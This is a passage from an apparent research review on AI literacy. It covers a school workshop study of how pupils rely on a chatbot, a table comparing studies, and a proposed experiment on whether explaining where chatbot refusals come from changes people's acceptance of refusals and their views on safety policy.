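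A workshop in a French school produced a similar gap between what people said and what they did. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils who attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail with 40 who did not. Two days later, the pupils, mostly aged 13 to 15, used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information.

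Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor requests, compared with 66.7% in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other group. Their final answers were slightly better, scoring 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3. Yet their stated views of AI hardly changed, and those views did not predict how well they did.

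The school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. The workshop also combined an explanation of language models with practice in checking answers, and the practice alone may explain the result. Clerc and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru in which a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations. So teaching people about AI doesn't reliably change how they use it, and practice may matter more than theory.

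### Views on safety policy

None of these studies asked whether people accept refusals or support safety rules.

| Study | Knowledge of training | Attribution of mind | Reliance on answers | Views on safety policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | A quiz for the machine-video group only | Yes | Yes, in the second experiment | No |
| Pope and Tedre | Yes, from written explanations | No | No | No |
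| Fan and colleagues | Mostly self-rated | No | Persuasion only | No |
| Clerc and colleagues | No | No | How pupils checked and questioned the chatbot | No |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | No | In part: empathy, motives and seeming human | Ratings of trust only | No |

A direct test would change people's beliefs about where a model's refusals come from, then measure how the same people react to refusals. Two experiments described earlier each did part of this. DiGiuseppe and Robison changed what people believed about ChatGPT's training data, but then measured persuasion. Zheng and colleagues measured reactions to refusals, but varied the refusals and not people's beliefs about where they come from.

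Researchers could randomly assign people to read one of three short texts. The first would explain how post-training teaches a model to refuse by changing its weights, and the second how an external filter blocks replies. The third would be about something unrelated, such as how data centres are cooled. Each of the first two explanations is true of some refusals, so researchers wouldn't have to deceive anyone. Neither text should mention dangerous requests or free speech, because an argument about harm or censorship could change people's opinions by itself.

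The code for Fan and colleagues' tutorial is public, so another team could easily add questions about refusals and regulation at the end. But in the task on harmful requests, participants presumably earn a higher reward for choosing the refusal, which suggests that refusing is correct. A fairer version would also show a model learning to refuse something harmless.

The researchers would need to measure several things separately:

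- **Earlier beliefs.** A survey two weeks beforehand would ask what people think lies under a chatbot's safety training, among many other questions, so that the purpose isn't obvious.
- **Knowledge.** After reading, people would judge new cases, such as whether switching off a filter would bring back a particular answer.
- **Acceptance of refusals.** Everyone would judge the same refusals, some of dangerous requests and some of innocent ones, such as how to pick the lock on one's own shed.
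- **Policy.** Questions would cover compulsory safety tests and whether websites should host models with their refusals removed.
- **A real choice.** People would finish the study with either an ordinary chatbot or one that refuses less.

If the text about post-training improves people's knowledge but changes nothing else, their theory of refusals probably matters little to whether they accept refusals. If acceptance changes mainly among people who had held the neutral-core view, that would be good evidence that the view affects acceptance. If it changes just as much among people who already understood post-training, the text must have worked in some other way, perhaps by making the company seem careful.

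An average effect of zero would be harder to interpret, because people may draw opposite conclusions from the same explanation. Before the experiment, the researchers should therefore predict whose views will shift in which direction. They should also repeat the questions months later, since Kempton's interviewee Bill had forgotten his new theory of thermostats after seven months.

The experiment would have to be large, because DiGiuseppe and Robison's stronger warning had only small effects on people's general attitudes to chatbots. Researchers would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, and about 1,600 for an effect of 0.10. Chen and colleagues planned their first experiment around an effect of 0.5 and had fewer than 120 people in each group.
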